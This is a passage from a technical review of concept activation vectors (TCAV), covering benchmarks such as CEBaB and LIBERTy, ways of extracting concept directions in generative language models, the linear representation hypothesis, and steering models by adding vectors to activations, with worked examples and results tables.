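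The published TCAV score describes a whole class and can't be compared with a change in probabilities for a single review, so Abraham and colleagues adapted it. For each star rating k, they took the raw sensitivity of that rating's logit to the concept and passed it through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

prediction for rating k = tanh(∇h_k(f(x)) · v)

They point out that Kim and colleagues had allowed for measures that use the size of the sensitivities. That supports replacing the count, but a derivative still doesn't estimate a finite change, because the formula doesn't include how far the edit moves the activations. If an edit moves them ten units and the logit changes at a constant rate along the way, the logit changes by ten times the sensitivity.

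The tanh keeps the numbers in the right range but doesn't convert logits into probabilities. If a step raises all five logits by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, yet the formula predicts a rise for every rating.

### Close to predicting nothing

To predict how the classifier's output for the lobster review would change if the food were bad, the baseline finds another review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise. It runs that review through the classifier and subtracts the output for the lobster review. A separate model supplies the aspect labels.

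The table shows the errors of the main competing methods for BERT with five star ratings. S-Learner is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels. INLP deletes a concept's directions from the activations, as in amnesic probing. "Random" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Size error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
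| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Baseline (similar review) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Adapted TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Two other methods, CONEXP and CausaLM, did no better than the baseline on any of the three measures. CONEXP compares average outputs for reviews with different labels, and CausaLM retrains the language model to forget a concept. Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods can't beat the baseline and that the field needs better ones.

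The adapted TCAV nearly matches the baseline by L2 distance and beats it on GPT-2 (0.68 compared with 0.72), but its results are roughly what a method would get by always predicting no change. Its L2 distance and size error are almost equal, and its cosine distance is 1.00. If all the effects were equally large, these figures would imply true effects with a length of about 0.82 and TCAV predictions with a length of about 0.04.

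For the LSTM, CausaLM's L2 distance and size error were both 0.76 and its cosine distance was 1.00, the same scores it would have had by always predicting zero. Its L2 distance was still lower than the baseline's (0.86), so always predicting zero can score better than the baseline on this measure.

Near-zero predictions would also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. The adapted TCAV estimated the size of effects fairly well for classifiers with two classes, but worse than random for those with five. With two classes, a complete switch from one to the other has a length of 1.41, while the average effect for BERT was only about 0.3. Most edits must have changed the output very little, so predicting almost nothing was often nearly right. (The paper's text says that TCAV was also worse than random with three classes, but its results table shows it slightly ahead for all four models.)

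### A direction without an opinion

The cosine distance was between 0.99 and 1.02 for every classifier and number of classes. The small size of the predictions can't explain this, because cosine distance doesn't depend on size. The choice of CAV is a more likely cause.

To find the "food" direction, Abraham and colleagues trained a support vector machine to separate reviews that praise or criticise the food from reviews that don't mention it. In the whole dataset, 5,726 texts are positive about the food and 5,526 are negative. The two opinions largely cancel, like the very dark and very bright pictures in the "unusual lighting" example, leaving a direction for mentioning food. In 39% of CEBaB's edit pairs, both versions mention the aspect, one favourably and one unfavourably, so this CAV doesn't represent the difference between them.

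The adapted TCAV also isn't given the edit whose effect it is supposed to predict. Adding praise of the food to a review that doesn't mention it should have the opposite effect to adding criticism, but TCAV makes the same prediction for both. The baseline, S-Learner and CONEXP all receive the direction of the change, and Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason these methods did better.

INLP doesn't receive it either, yet had the lowest cosine distance for BERT. It uses the same type of linear classifier as TCAV, but changes the activations and reruns the rest of the network. This suggests that the activations contain usable linear information about the aspects, which the adapted TCAV didn't use. INLP isn't reliable, though, since its cosine distance on GPT-2 was also 1.00.

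CEBaB is therefore good evidence against using the size of a sensitivity to predict the effect of changing a single text, but only weak evidence against the published TCAV score, which is not such a prediction. A fairer test would use a relative CAV that separates praise of the food from criticism, and check whether a positive sensitivity for "five stars" goes with a rise in that rating's probability when a review is edited to describe the food more favorably. Even this CAV could be entangled with service, in Nicolson and colleagues' sense, if reviews that praise the food also tend to praise the service.

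It would also have to account for asymmetric effects. Changing a review from no comment on the service to a complaint lowered BERT's predicted rating by 0.89 stars on average, while changing it from no comment to praise raised the rating by only 0.45. A derivative at the neutral review predicts equal and opposite changes for equal steps in the two directions.

### Longer texts with a known causal model

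Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human editors in a later benchmark, *LIBERTy*. They argue that edits written by people test how well a method imitates human editing. In earlier work on CEBaB, explanations based on edits by a language model did better than those based on similar reviews, but on *LIBERTy* they did worse.

LIBERTy has three datasets. In them, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements. The texts average 311–351 words, and each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 test pairs.

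For the interviews, the researchers draw a nurse's gender, age and race at random, then use equations with some random noise to compute other concepts from them, such as the nurse's department. GPT-4o writes an interview that fits these values, a template and some invented personal details. To produce the counterfactual, the researchers change one value and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping the noise, template and personal details the same. GPT-4o then writes the interview again. The researchers always use the model's most probable next token, so the wording doesn't vary by chance.

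LIBERTy and CEBaB measure different effects. CEBaB's editors tried to change one concept and hold everything else constant. In one LIBERTy example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because department depends on gender in the equations, so the measured "effect of gender" includes the effect of the move. A method that correctly predicted what happens if *only* the gender changes would be marked wrong in LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that the equations needn't match the real world, since the benchmark measures effects on the model being explained. That is a fair defence of synthetic texts, but the equations still determine which other concepts change.

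### How well TCAV's vectors rank concepts

Toker and colleagues tested TCAV's vectors only as part of another method, ConceptSHAP, which measures how well a small added network can recover the classifier's performance from the activations' dot products with a set of concept vectors. A concept's importance is the average improvement from adding its vector, over all orders of adding the vectors. Suppose food alone recovers 60% of the performance, service alone 30%, and both together 80%. Food then gets (60 + 50) / 2 = 55 points and service gets (30 + 20) / 2 = 25.

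These scores are on a different scale from causal effects, so the researchers compare rankings. Their measure, *order-faithfulness*, is the share of concept pairs that a method ranks in the right order. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. They applied ConceptSHAP to three models trained for the tasks: DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table averages the published results for these models and compares them with two methods that look for a similar text. One matches the values of the other concepts, much like CEBaB's baseline, and the other compares the activations of a DeBERTa model trained on the same task.

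| Dataset | TCAV vectors in ConceptSHAP | Similar text, by concepts | Similar text, by activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse interviews | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Medical posts | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Personal statements | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The TCAV vectors did no better than chance. Random rankings of seven or eight concepts would typically score between about 0.35 and 0.65, and six of the nine individual results fall within this range. The lowest, for T5 on the medical posts, was 0.19, or 4 correct pairs out of 21.

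But ConceptSHAP measures how useful the information along a vector is for recovering the classifier's performance. It never uses the derivative of a logit along the CAV, so this isn't a test of TCAV's sensitivities. A concept can score well just because it occurs alongside an important one, and symptoms in the medical posts tend to occur together because the disease determines all of them. On CEBaB, ConceptSHAP's L2 and cosine distances for BERT (1.25 and 1.11) had also been worse than random. For a concept such as race, which has four values in the interviews, one vector can't represent every possible change.

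The best method in the table also has an advantage because it searches with a DeBERTa model trained on the task, which is nearly a copy of one of the models it explains. In the tests on individual texts, the method's average error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Its order-faithfulness for GPT-4o was 0.70, hardly better than the 0.67 for matching by concepts.

Deleting a concept from the activations was less successful on the medical posts, where a symptom can be absent, than INLP had been on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues used LEACE, a newer method that removes all linear information about a concept. Its order-faithfulness was 0.46 on individual texts, compared with 0.69 for matching by concepts. When used to rank concepts for a whole model, LEACE scored 0.62, well above the TCAV vectors' 0.33 on the same posts.

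### Measuring the change directly

An analyst who has both versions of a text can measure the effect by comparing the model's outputs, without an explanation method, even if only the model's developer can see its activations. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2. For the personal statements, GPT-4o's predictions changed less in response to changes in race (0.42), gender (0.21) and age (0.36) than those of the three trained models did. The researchers suspect that its developers reduced its sensitivity to such traits.

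In the interviews, however, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to a change of race (0.72) than any of the other four models. It also reacted strongly to a change of department (1.20), and in the equations race influences department. The figure for race may therefore come largely from department, and only edits that change race alone could show whether it does.

Neither benchmark tests TCAV's derivative on a recent generative model. CEBaB's newest model was several years old in 2022, and LIBERTy did not test TCAV's vectors on Llama-3.1 or GPT-4o, the two models it did not train. *MCCE* (2024) used CEBaB with Llama-3, but trained the model as a sentiment classifier. *MCCE* also withheld one or two of the four aspects from the explanation methods, which is realistic because analysts rarely know every concept that matters.

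Other work uses changed inputs to test different kinds of explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that a language model cites when explaining its answer with the concepts that change the answer when they are edited in the question. *MIB* (2025) tests directions and features inside language models, including those from sparse autoencoders, by intervening on them using counterfactual inputs.

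*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) is closer to TCAV because it compares several measures, including gradient-based scores and linear probe weights, on the features of sparse autoencoders. It reports that the scores' faithfulness depends on the type of edit, and that they fail for edits that remove something.

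## How are concept vectors found and tested in generative language models?

TCAV takes the derivative of a single number, such as a classifier's score for "zebra" or "toxic". A model that writes text has no such class score, so anyone applying TCAV to it must first choose a number to represent its output, and then choose which of its many activations to vary.

### A substitute for the class

Suppose a prompt contains a film review and ends with "Overall, the film was". At the last position, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 for LLaMA-2). The simplest way to apply TCAV is to replace the class logit in the formula from Kim and colleagues with the logit of one token, such as "good". But if moving the activation along the concept vector raises all the logits equally, "good" has a positive sensitivity even though it becomes no more likely.

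The difference between two logits avoids this problem, because it equals the log of the odds between the two words:

log [P(good) / P(bad)] = h_good − h_bad

The conceptual sensitivity is then

S(x) = (∇h_good − ∇h_bad) · v

S(x) is positive if a very small step along v makes "good" more likely relative to "bad". If the step raises the "good" logit at a rate of 0.5 and the "bad" logit at a rate of 0.8, S(x) is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, while the "good" logit alone would give 0.5. S(x) doesn't include the logits of other words, so the same step could also make "long" more likely relative to both.

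For an answer of several tokens, y₁ to y_n, the analyst can use the log-probability of the whole answer:

log P(answer | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

The analyst appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once and differentiates the sum. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so a comparison of two answers works best if they have similar lengths. The sum also covers only one wording, and many others could mean the same thing. Even "yes" has variants, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) counts three capitalisations of each word, with and without a leading space, and divides the total probability of "yes" by the combined total for "yes" and "no".

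The positions matter too. With g_i again the gradient for token i, moving only the last of T positions gives a sensitivity of g_T·v. Moving all of them gives

S(x) = g₁·v + g₂·v + … + g_T·v

These can have opposite signs, for example if the last token contributes 0.2 and the earlier ones −0.5 in total. A TCAV score for a generative model therefore means little unless the analyst reports which output, layer and token positions it uses.

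Finally, an analyst needs a set of prompts to replace the inputs of the class. They could add the same ending to each of 200 film reviews and report the share for which S(x) is positive.

### Getting a vector

The most direct way to find a concept vector is to contrast prompts that differ in the concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied whether Anthropic's Claude models can report concepts that a researcher has placed in their activations. To get a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the residual stream for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted the recording for a control prompt. Both recordings came from the last token before the model's reply, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. With only one pair of prompts, the vector includes every accidental difference between them. With many prompts on each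 side, the vector is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, and accidental differences tend to average out.

Writing good contrasting prompts for dozens of concepts is slow, so Lindsey also used a recipe that needs only a word:

1. Insert the word, in lowercase, into the prompt "Tell me about {word}."
2. Record the residual stream at the last token before the reply, as before.
3. Do the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "laughter" and "vinegar", and average the results.
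4. Subtract this average from the recording for the word.

The subtraction should cancel whatever all the prompts share, such as the request for information. But with only one example of the concept, the peculiarities of that example are not averaged out. "Silver", for instance, could mean a metal, a colour or a medal. Lindsey also records the activations when the model is about to explain the word, so the vector for "bread" may partly represent an upcoming explanation of bread, which differs from a mention of bread in a recipe. The opposite direction has no obvious meaning, as Lindsey notes, so a low TCAV score for "bread" would be hard to interpret.

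Training a linear probe is the method closest to the original TCAV. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) trains a classifier on one layer's activations for contrasting texts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and uses the resulting CAV to steer the model. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a probe on every layer except the earliest. They compared three ways of getting one vector per sentence and found none consistently best: the last token's activations, the average over all tokens, and the largest value of each activation over all tokens.

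### Recursive feature machines

The fourth recipe starts with a non-linear predictor and extracts a direction from it. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a method called a recursive feature machine (RFM). They label prompts 1 if they show the concept and 0 if they don't, and record the last token's activations at every layer. As few as 64 prompts can be enough. For each layer, the method then works as follows:

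1. Fit a predictor f that estimates the label of a new point from the labels of the training points, with nearby points counting more. At first, distance has its ordinary meaning.
2. Compute the gradient of f at each training point. It shows which way the activations would have to move to change the prediction fastest.
3. Combine the gradients into a matrix, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Measure distances again with √((a − a′)ᵀM(a − a′)), which makes differences count more in the directions that affected the prediction. Fit f again and repeat.
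5. Take the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the predictions change most, as the concept vector.

If f were linear, with weights w, every gradient would be w and the result would be w / ‖w‖, the CAV of an ordinary probe. The result differs from that CAV when f is nonlinear. In the "unusual lighting" example, the concept covers both very dark and very bright pictures, so the gradients at the dark and bright ends might be (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Their average is zero, but both add the same positive amount to M, whose top eigenvector is (1, 0). The method therefore finds the brightness axis, which a difference of means would miss.

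The method finds an axis but not which direction along it to use, because (−1, 0) is an equally good eigenvector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), which uses RFMs alongside four simpler methods, picks the sign that makes the vector correlate positively with the labels. This works for ordinary concepts, but for unusual lighting neither sign is right, so TCAV's count of positive sensitivities has no clear meaning.

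Beaglehole and colleagues report that the best detectors of invented facts ("hallucinations") included an RFM, but its margins over linear methods were often small. On the HaluEval test with Llama-3.1-8B, combining all layers gave 93.8% accuracy with RFMs and 93.5% with logistic regression. Using only the best single layer, logistic regression did better, with 92.8% compared with 91.6% for the RFM. The RFM had a clearer advantage when the researchers applied directions learned from question answering to a more general set of hallucinations. In that test, the single-layer F1 scores were 0.67 for the RFM, 0.62 for linear regression and 0.24 for logistic regression. Combining layers raised these scores to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.64 respectively, which narrowed the RFM's lead.

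The table lists where each recipe takes its activations.

| Recipe | Layer | Token position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrasting prompts (Lindsey) | About two thirds of the way through | Last token before the reply |
| "Tell me about {word}" (Lindsey) | About two thirds of the way through | Last token before the reply |
| Linear probe (Hazenoot and colleagues) | All but the earliest | Last token, average or maximum |
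| RFM (Beaglehole and colleagues) | Every layer | Last token |

### The linear representation hypothesis

All four recipes return a direction even if the model doesn't represent the concept as one. The linear representation hypothesis is that models do represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday point about 51° apart, so no single direction means "one day later".

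The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so it is more useful to ask which concepts are represented linearly in which model and layer. The answer can depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. GPT-J and OLMo 7B represented common pairings such as country and capital linearly, but researchers found no linear representation of rare ones such as company and chief executive.

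Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They point out that people use "linear" in three senses: pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ by the same direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. Their theory connects the three at the last step of the model, where a vector λ for the context meets a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y:

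P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y))

A concept is any factor that can change on its own, such as male to female. If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on are all positive multiples of one vector u, then u represents the concept among the words. It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α (λ·u)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So u is a direction for *measuring*. The dot product λ·u shows how strongly the context favours "queen" over "king", and the same u works for every pair.

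Changing the concept takes a different direction, s. Adding s to λ should make female words more likely without affecting anything else that can vary independently, such as whether the next word is English or French. Park and colleagues show that s must satisfy

s·u > 0 and s·u′ = 0

for the measuring direction u′ of each such other concept.

Suppose the measuring directions are u = (1, 0) for female and u′ = (1, 1) for French, with α = 1 for both. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of both female words and French words by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of female words by 1 and leaves those of French words unchanged. A TCAV test along u would therefore find that "female" pushes the model towards French, although a step along the right direction, (1, −1), has no such effect.

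This is close to the earlier distinction between filters, which detect a concept, and patterns, which describe the change it makes. There is one important difference. A probe trained on text in which French passages are mostly about men will learn that correlation, but u comes from pairs of words and doesn't include it. The direction for intervening can come from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", provided that nothing but gender changes. Such pairs are hard to find, so Park and colleagues usually compute s from u instead:

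s = Cov(γ)⁻¹ u

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula relies on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French reveals little about whether it is female.

The formula also gives a new way of measuring angles, in which independent concepts are perpendicular. Ordinary angles have no special status here, because stretching all the context vectors along one axis and shrinking the word vectors to compensate would change the cosine similarities but leave every probability the same. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the versions of the hypothesis differ on whether two such sets of vectors count as the same representation. TCAV with a difference of means avoids this problem, since rescaling the activations doesn't change the signs of the sensitivities.

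Park and colleagues found directions for concepts such as gender, language and plural forms in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and the directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular. This near-perpendicularity is weak evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in absolute value. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports the same perpendicularity practically everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict it.

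The theory is narrower than its frequent citation suggests. Lee and colleagues stress that it covers only the last layer, whereas most concept vectors come from the middle of the model. It also requires pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that no such pairs capture the contrast between "untruthful" and "truthful". Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Evidence for a vector from a middle layer, such as layer 20, still has to come from experiments.

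### The same concept in another format

One such experiment tests whether a vector holds across prompt formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and past tense, on two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion). Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" and "cold", and then a new word to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

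The researchers built two vectors from the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention step. To find the heads that most affect the answer, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the outputs of the most effective heads is a *function vector*. For the second vector, they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. They call the sum of those outputs a *concept vector*, but "invariant vector" is a clearer name because "concept vector" usually means any direction that represents a concept.

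The two searches found mostly different heads, with between 0 and 4 in common among the top 20 from each, depending on the model. In the larger Llama model, function vectors grouped by format, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 within a type of format. Function vectors for the same relation in different formats were almost perpendicular. Invariant vectors grouped mainly by relation, though some similarity within formats remained (0.55). They grouped by relation partly because the researchers chose the heads for this property.

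A more informative test used new prompts. The researchers mixed examples of antonyms and English–French translation, then gave the word "salty". The larger Llama model assigned a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and only 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

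| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Invariant vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, open | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (French words for "sweet") | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

These figures come from one word, at the layer where each vector worked best. Across all the tests, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while invariant vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Invariant vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains. The heads that represented the relation most consistently were not the ones that produced the answer, so encoding a relation was again separate from using it.

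The result is a warning about CAVs, but it doesn't apply to them directly, because neither vector has a reference subtracted. If each function vector were the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, with all parts perpendicular to one another, two relations in the same format would have a cosine similarity of 9/10, and the same relation in two formats would have one of 1/10, much like the published pattern. Subtracting the average over other relations in the same format would leave only the relation part. If format and relation do add up this simply, using reference examples in the same format as the concept examples would solve much of the problem. Extracting the vector again from a second format would test whether it did.

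### Measuring what a text is about

Hazenoot and colleagues tested how well vectors classify sentences from company reports and news articles by topic. Three experts had labelled whether each sentence concerned environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters, with 2,000 sentences for each topic. In four unchanged models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-it), the researchers compared linear probes and RFM vectors with the model's own yes-or-no answer. They also tested an embedding model (which turns each sentence into a vector), a classifier based on word and word-pair frequencies, and published classifiers that other researchers had trained for the task. The table gives the best accuracy that each method reached with any model.

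| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own answer | 0.930 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| First RFM vector | 0.936 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| Linear probe | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| Embedding model | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.836 |
| Word frequencies | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.856 |
| Specially trained classifier | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.897 |

The probe figures come from cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences, while those for the RFM and the model's own answer come from 500 test sentences. When the researchers used the same split for the probe as for the RFM, the probe still beat the model's own answer in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. The difference was significant in nine. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from the model's answer.

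Another explanation is that the probe learned the experts' labelling habits from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the model had only a definition of the topic. The probe did better with more labels, matching the model's own answer in 8 of the 12 combinations with 100 labels and in 11 with 250. On governance, counting words was almost as accurate as probing a language model, so much of the probe's success there may come from vocabulary.

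The probe also beat the first RFM vector in all 12 combinations on the same split, by 4.3 points on average. The two methods differed in more than their directions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Beaglehole and colleagues. The probes had a trained second stage that learned a weight for each layer, whereas the RFM scores were plain averages over layers. Beaglehole and colleagues had trained such a stage for their RFMs too.

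The accuracy of both methods depended on the text the researchers put around each sentence. Across seven versions of this text, accuracy on governance varied by 7–9 points for the RFM vectors and by 3–5 points for the last-token probe. This variation is as large as most of the differences between methods.

The researchers also mixed sentences into paragraphs of ten and checked whether the scores rose with the number of sentences on the topic. The rank correlation was 0.82–0.93 for probes on averaged activations and 0.41–0.83 for the mean of five RFM vectors. The probes have an advantage in this test because an averaged linear score should rise almost automatically with the share of relevant text. This property is still useful for estimating how much of a report concerns governance.

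### TCAV itself on generative models

These studies test how well a vector detects a concept, or what happens when someone adds it to the model's activations. Researchers very rarely apply the full TCAV procedure, with a derivative, a score and a significance test, to generative models. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes steering as the main use of CAVs in large language models, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives sentiment classification as its example of CAVs in language. Even the newest refinements of TCAV, by Schnoor and colleagues and in *E-TCAV*, define the score for a class logit.

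The closest case is *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). It applies TCAV to activations from models that process both text and video, repeats the procedure 25 times and compares each concept with a random one. But the output is the logit of a classifier that predicts how learners interact with a video, so the scores don't concern generated text. The scores also differ slightly from ordinary TCAV scores because an input counts only if the logit's sensitivity to the concept exceeds its sensitivity to the random concept. This is equivalent to computing an ordinary TCAV score with the vector obtained by subtracting the random concept's vector from the concept's vector.

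Wenkmann and Garreau included a generative model, SmolLM2, but studied only how much the results vary. Abraham and colleagues used GPT-2 as a classifier and replaced the TCAV score with raw sensitivities. None of this work shows whether a TCAV score predicts what a model will write.

The ESG sentences could be used to test directly whether the model uses the governance direction when it answers. The output could be the log-odds of "yes" against "no" when the model is asked whether a sentence concerns governance, and the vector could be a difference of means from the training sentences. An analyst would compute the sensitivity for each of the 500 test sentences, then repeat this with new training samples and with the vectors for the other two topics. If the governance vector raised the odds of "yes" no more consistently than the others did, the model would be making little use of the direction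 that detects governance, which could explain why the probe was more accurate than the model's answers.

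## What happens when the vector is added to the activations?

Steering moves a layer's activations along the concept vector, while TCAV only computes the derivative in that direction. A researcher replaces the activations a with a + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the step size, and the rest of the network computes its output from the new activations. If α is tiny, the logit changes by about αS, where S is its conceptual sensitivity. But changing what a model writes usually takes a much larger step.

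### From a slope to a step

For a smooth network, a Taylor expansion shows what the sensitivity leaves out:

h(a + αv) = h(a) + αS + (α²/2) vᵀHv + …

As before, h maps the activations to the logit, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the logit's second derivatives. The number vᵀHv is the rate at which the sensitivity changes along v. The term containing it grows with the square of α, so it can outweigh the term containing S when α is large.

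This explains the earlier example with the logit a₁·a₂, the CAV (0.8, 0.6) and the input (−1, 0.5), where a step of 1 raised the logit despite a negative sensitivity. H has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so vᵀHv is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The higher terms are all zero, which leaves

h(a + αv) = −0.5 − 0.2α + 0.48α²

Subtracting the vector (a step of −1) also raises the logit, from −0.5 to 0.18. You can't detect this from the sensitivity S, because reversing v always reverses the sign of S.

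In a network built from ReLUs and linear layers, H is zero almost everywhere. But the slope changes abruptly wherever an activation crosses zero, so a long step can still have the opposite effect of a short one.

When a language model generates text, researchers usually add the vector at many token positions, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. They therefore have to judge whole replies instead of a single logit.

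### A step chosen by the probe

In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang and colleagues choose the step separately for each input. Their probe is a logistic regression, which gives the concept a probability of

P(a) = sigmoid(w·a + b)

The CAV is v = w / ‖w‖, so w·v = ‖w‖, and a step of α changes the number inside the sigmoid to

w·a + b + α‖w‖

To reach a target probability p₀, this number has to equal log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). Solving for α gives

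α = [log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − b − w·a] / ‖w‖

This matches the published formula, although the paper uses two different symbols for the target probability. The method does not change an input if the probe's probability for it is already on the desired side of the target.

The classifier from the earlier example had w = (4, 3) and b = −5. Suppose we want to lower the concept's probability to 0.1, where the log-odds are log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. At (1, 1), the classifier gives a probability of 0.88, and the step is (−2.20 − 2) / 5 = −0.84. At (2, 1), it gives 0.998, and the step is −1.64. The length of the step depends on b, which has no effect on a TCAV score.

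A step along w is the shortest one that makes the probe detect the concept, because w is perpendicular to the probe's boundary. But the step may not change the text. The probe uses w as a filter to subtract noise, so the step may mostly change that noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, one tuned for chat and one not. They used about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts for each CAV. One version labels the activations by the prompt alone, and the other keeps only prompts whose replies actually show or lack the concept. The table gives the average toxicity of replies to 1,000 very toxic prompts, rated from 0 to 1 by an automated service.

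| Method | Chat model | Model without chat tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.181 | 0.415 |
| Prompt asking for harmless text | 0.191 | 0.445 |
| Vector from prompt pairs, fixed step | 0.162 | 0.403 |
| CAV, labelled by prompt | 0.123 | 0.349 |
| CAV, labelled by reply | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The better CAV halved toxicity in the chat model but reduced it by only 16% in the model without chat tuning. Another method, which adjusts token probabilities directly, reached a toxicity score of 0.214 in the same model, but it often produced replies such as "What?", so the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

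The same CAV method had a less clear lead in turning the openings of negative film reviews into positive ones. In the chat model, it succeeded in 56% of cases with one set of labels and 50% with the other, compared with 53% for a prompt. The results don't include a success rate without steering, so they don't show how much any method raised it.

Zhang and colleagues credit both the vectors and setting the step size individually for each prompt. More toxic prompts did tend to get larger steps, as intended. However, the fixed-step method used for comparison also had a different vector, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the vector from that of the step size. Testing the same CAV with one fixed step for all prompts would have separated them.

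The method can also control several concepts at once by finding the smallest total step that satisfies every probe. When the researchers increased the strength of "sports" while also steering formality and sentiment, the replies became more about sports and the other two stayed fairly stable. Steering was most successful at layers soon after the tenth, roughly where the probes were most accurate. Some steered replies were odd. For example, when the chat model was steered towards sports and asked how to make a bomb, it refused to help with a bomb "or any other dangerous sports equipment".

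### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Most methods had 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model being steered wrote the other half.

The concepts came from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into a long list of feature values that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations by adding up one vector per active feature. Training needs no labels. A language model then proposes a description of each feature based on texts in which it is active. The encoder's weights are filters in the sense described earlier, while the decoder's vectors are closer to patterns.

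To test detection, Wu and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The texts without it included difficult cases that use a related word in another sense. To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and let another language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

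score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

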